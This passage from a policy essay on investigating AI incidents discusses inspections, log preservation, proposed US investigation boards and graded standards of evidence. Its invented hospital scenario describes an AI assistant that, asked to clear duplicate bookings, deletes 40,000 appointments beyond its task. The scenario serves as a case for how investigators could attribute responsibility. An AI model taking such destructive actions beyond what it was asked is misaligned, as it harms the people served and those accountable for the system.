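This is a reason to treat concealment more harshly than incomplete disclosure, rather than to ignore refusals. If a company reports an incident promptly and offers a confidential inspection, the documents it keeps out of the press should not count against it. It has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt if it hides the incident and then refuses an inspection after the victim finds out.

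### Inspections, preserved logs and a board

Confidential inspection depends on who the inspectors are and whom they can talk to. In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about access limits and redactions. Interviews are particularly important for finding out who knew what, because staff may remember warnings that nobody logged.

Such interviews work only if employees feel safe speaking. OpenAI fired three employees that month for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. Balesni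 also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, inspectors would learn less from them.

A duty to preserve logs would address the loss of evidence before anyone asks for it. The EU's code of practice requires companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. That helps once a company has noticed an incident, but the Medicare breach went unnoticed for almost two months, and the ordinary logs from that period mattered most.

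It would be better to keep all agent logs for a fairly short period, and place a hold on the relevant ones as soon as a credible complaint arrives, than to keep everything forever, which would be expensive and bad for privacy. The hold should also cover the model version, its instructions and its tools, because nobody can rerun the event without them. Companies could keep customers' text encrypted during the hold and let an inspector open only the disputed session.

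Two proposals in Congress would create a standing investigator:

| | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Senator Edward Markey | Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres |
| Where it would sit | An independent federal body | Inside the US cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| Main powers or limits | Subpoenas for evidence and witnesses | No regulatory or enforcement authority, no findings of civil or criminal liability |
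| Notable feature | Public reports; anonymous reporting of near misses | A majority vote to open an investigation |

ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes Markey's bill, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* covers the other bill, introduced on 18 November. Markey's board would fit the problem better because it could subpoena developers instead of relying on their goodwill. His near-miss system might also preserve some voluntary reporting, since companies could report anonymously.

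Attribution can serve its purpose without findings of liability. American air accident investigators do not determine liability, and the law keeps their board's reports out of civil damages cases, so airlines can co-operate with less fear of being sued over the conclusions. A board for AI could state which model did something, on whose instructions and after what warnings, and leave courts to decide who pays. It should go further than the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which could only determine whether an incident happened, because otherwise the developer's own account would go untested on the most disputed points.

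An American board would have no power over a Chinese developer, and other governments might not trust its verdict on an American one. But foreign victims would at least get an account of the incident that the developer had not written.

### An invented break-in at a hospital

Suppose somebody breaks into a hospital's booking system and deletes 40,000 appointments. Nobody is injured. The hospital's logs show 6,000 commands in two hours, all from a server belonging to a software firm that sells an office assistant built on another company's model. One of the firm's customers, a clinic that shares the booking system, had asked the assistant to "clear out duplicate bookings".

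Investigators could use a three-grade scale. "Possible" means the evidence justifies an investigation. "Reasonable grounds" has its usual meaning. "Clear and convincing" means investigators have tested the other serious explanations and found them much less likely.

| Grade | What investigators could say | Evidence without the developer's records | Evidence with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | An AI agent working through the firm's server deleted the bookings | The hospital's logs, including the server address and the speed of the commands | The same; the developer's records aren't needed yet |
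| Reasonable grounds | The assistant did it while carrying out the clinic's request | The firm's copy of the request and of the assistant's actions, matched to the hospital's logs | The developer's own record of the session, matched to the hospital's logs |
| Clear and convincing | The clinic did not ask for the deletion, no thief was involved, and the model went beyond its task | Probably out of reach, unless the firm kept complete transcripts and access to the same model version | Sealed transcripts, login records and reruns of the preserved model |

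The hospital's records alone would show that the break-in happened. The grades in the table concern responsibility for it, and investigators should grade each claim separately.

If the software firm had lost its records, investigators could search the developer's logs for an account whose requests line up with the hospital's commands, but unrelated accounts could also match by chance. Suppose an unrelated account is busy 10 percent of the time. It would match five well-separated commands about once in 100,000 tries, so among a million such accounts, about ten would match. With eight commands, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.01.

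For the highest grade, investigators would have to rule out both a thief using the clinic's account and an employee of the firm giving the assistant a hidden instruction. Login records and the full transcript could provide most of the evidence for this. Investigators could then run the preserved model 100 times with the clinic's request in a copy of the booking system. If it deleted other people's appointments in 12 runs, but in none after the firm removed the assistant's permission to edit them, the firm's choice of permissions clearly contributed. The developer would still have to answer for the model's tendency to delete them. The firm and the developer could both be responsible, and rerunning the model wouldn't show how to divide the blame between them.

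If the developer refuses even a confidential inspection, the refusal can count as evidence on the points its records would cover, such as whether the session was genuine, which version was running and whether earlier warnings had come in. It can't show what the firm's employees did on their own computers. The refusal alone also shouldn't raise a finding from "reasonable grounds" to "clear and convincing", because the rival explanations would remain untested.

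The timing of any deletion would matter too. Investigators could infer very little if the developer had erased the transcripts under its usual 30-day schedule before anyone complained, but they would have good reason to think the transcripts were damaging if it had erased them after receiving the hospital's letter.
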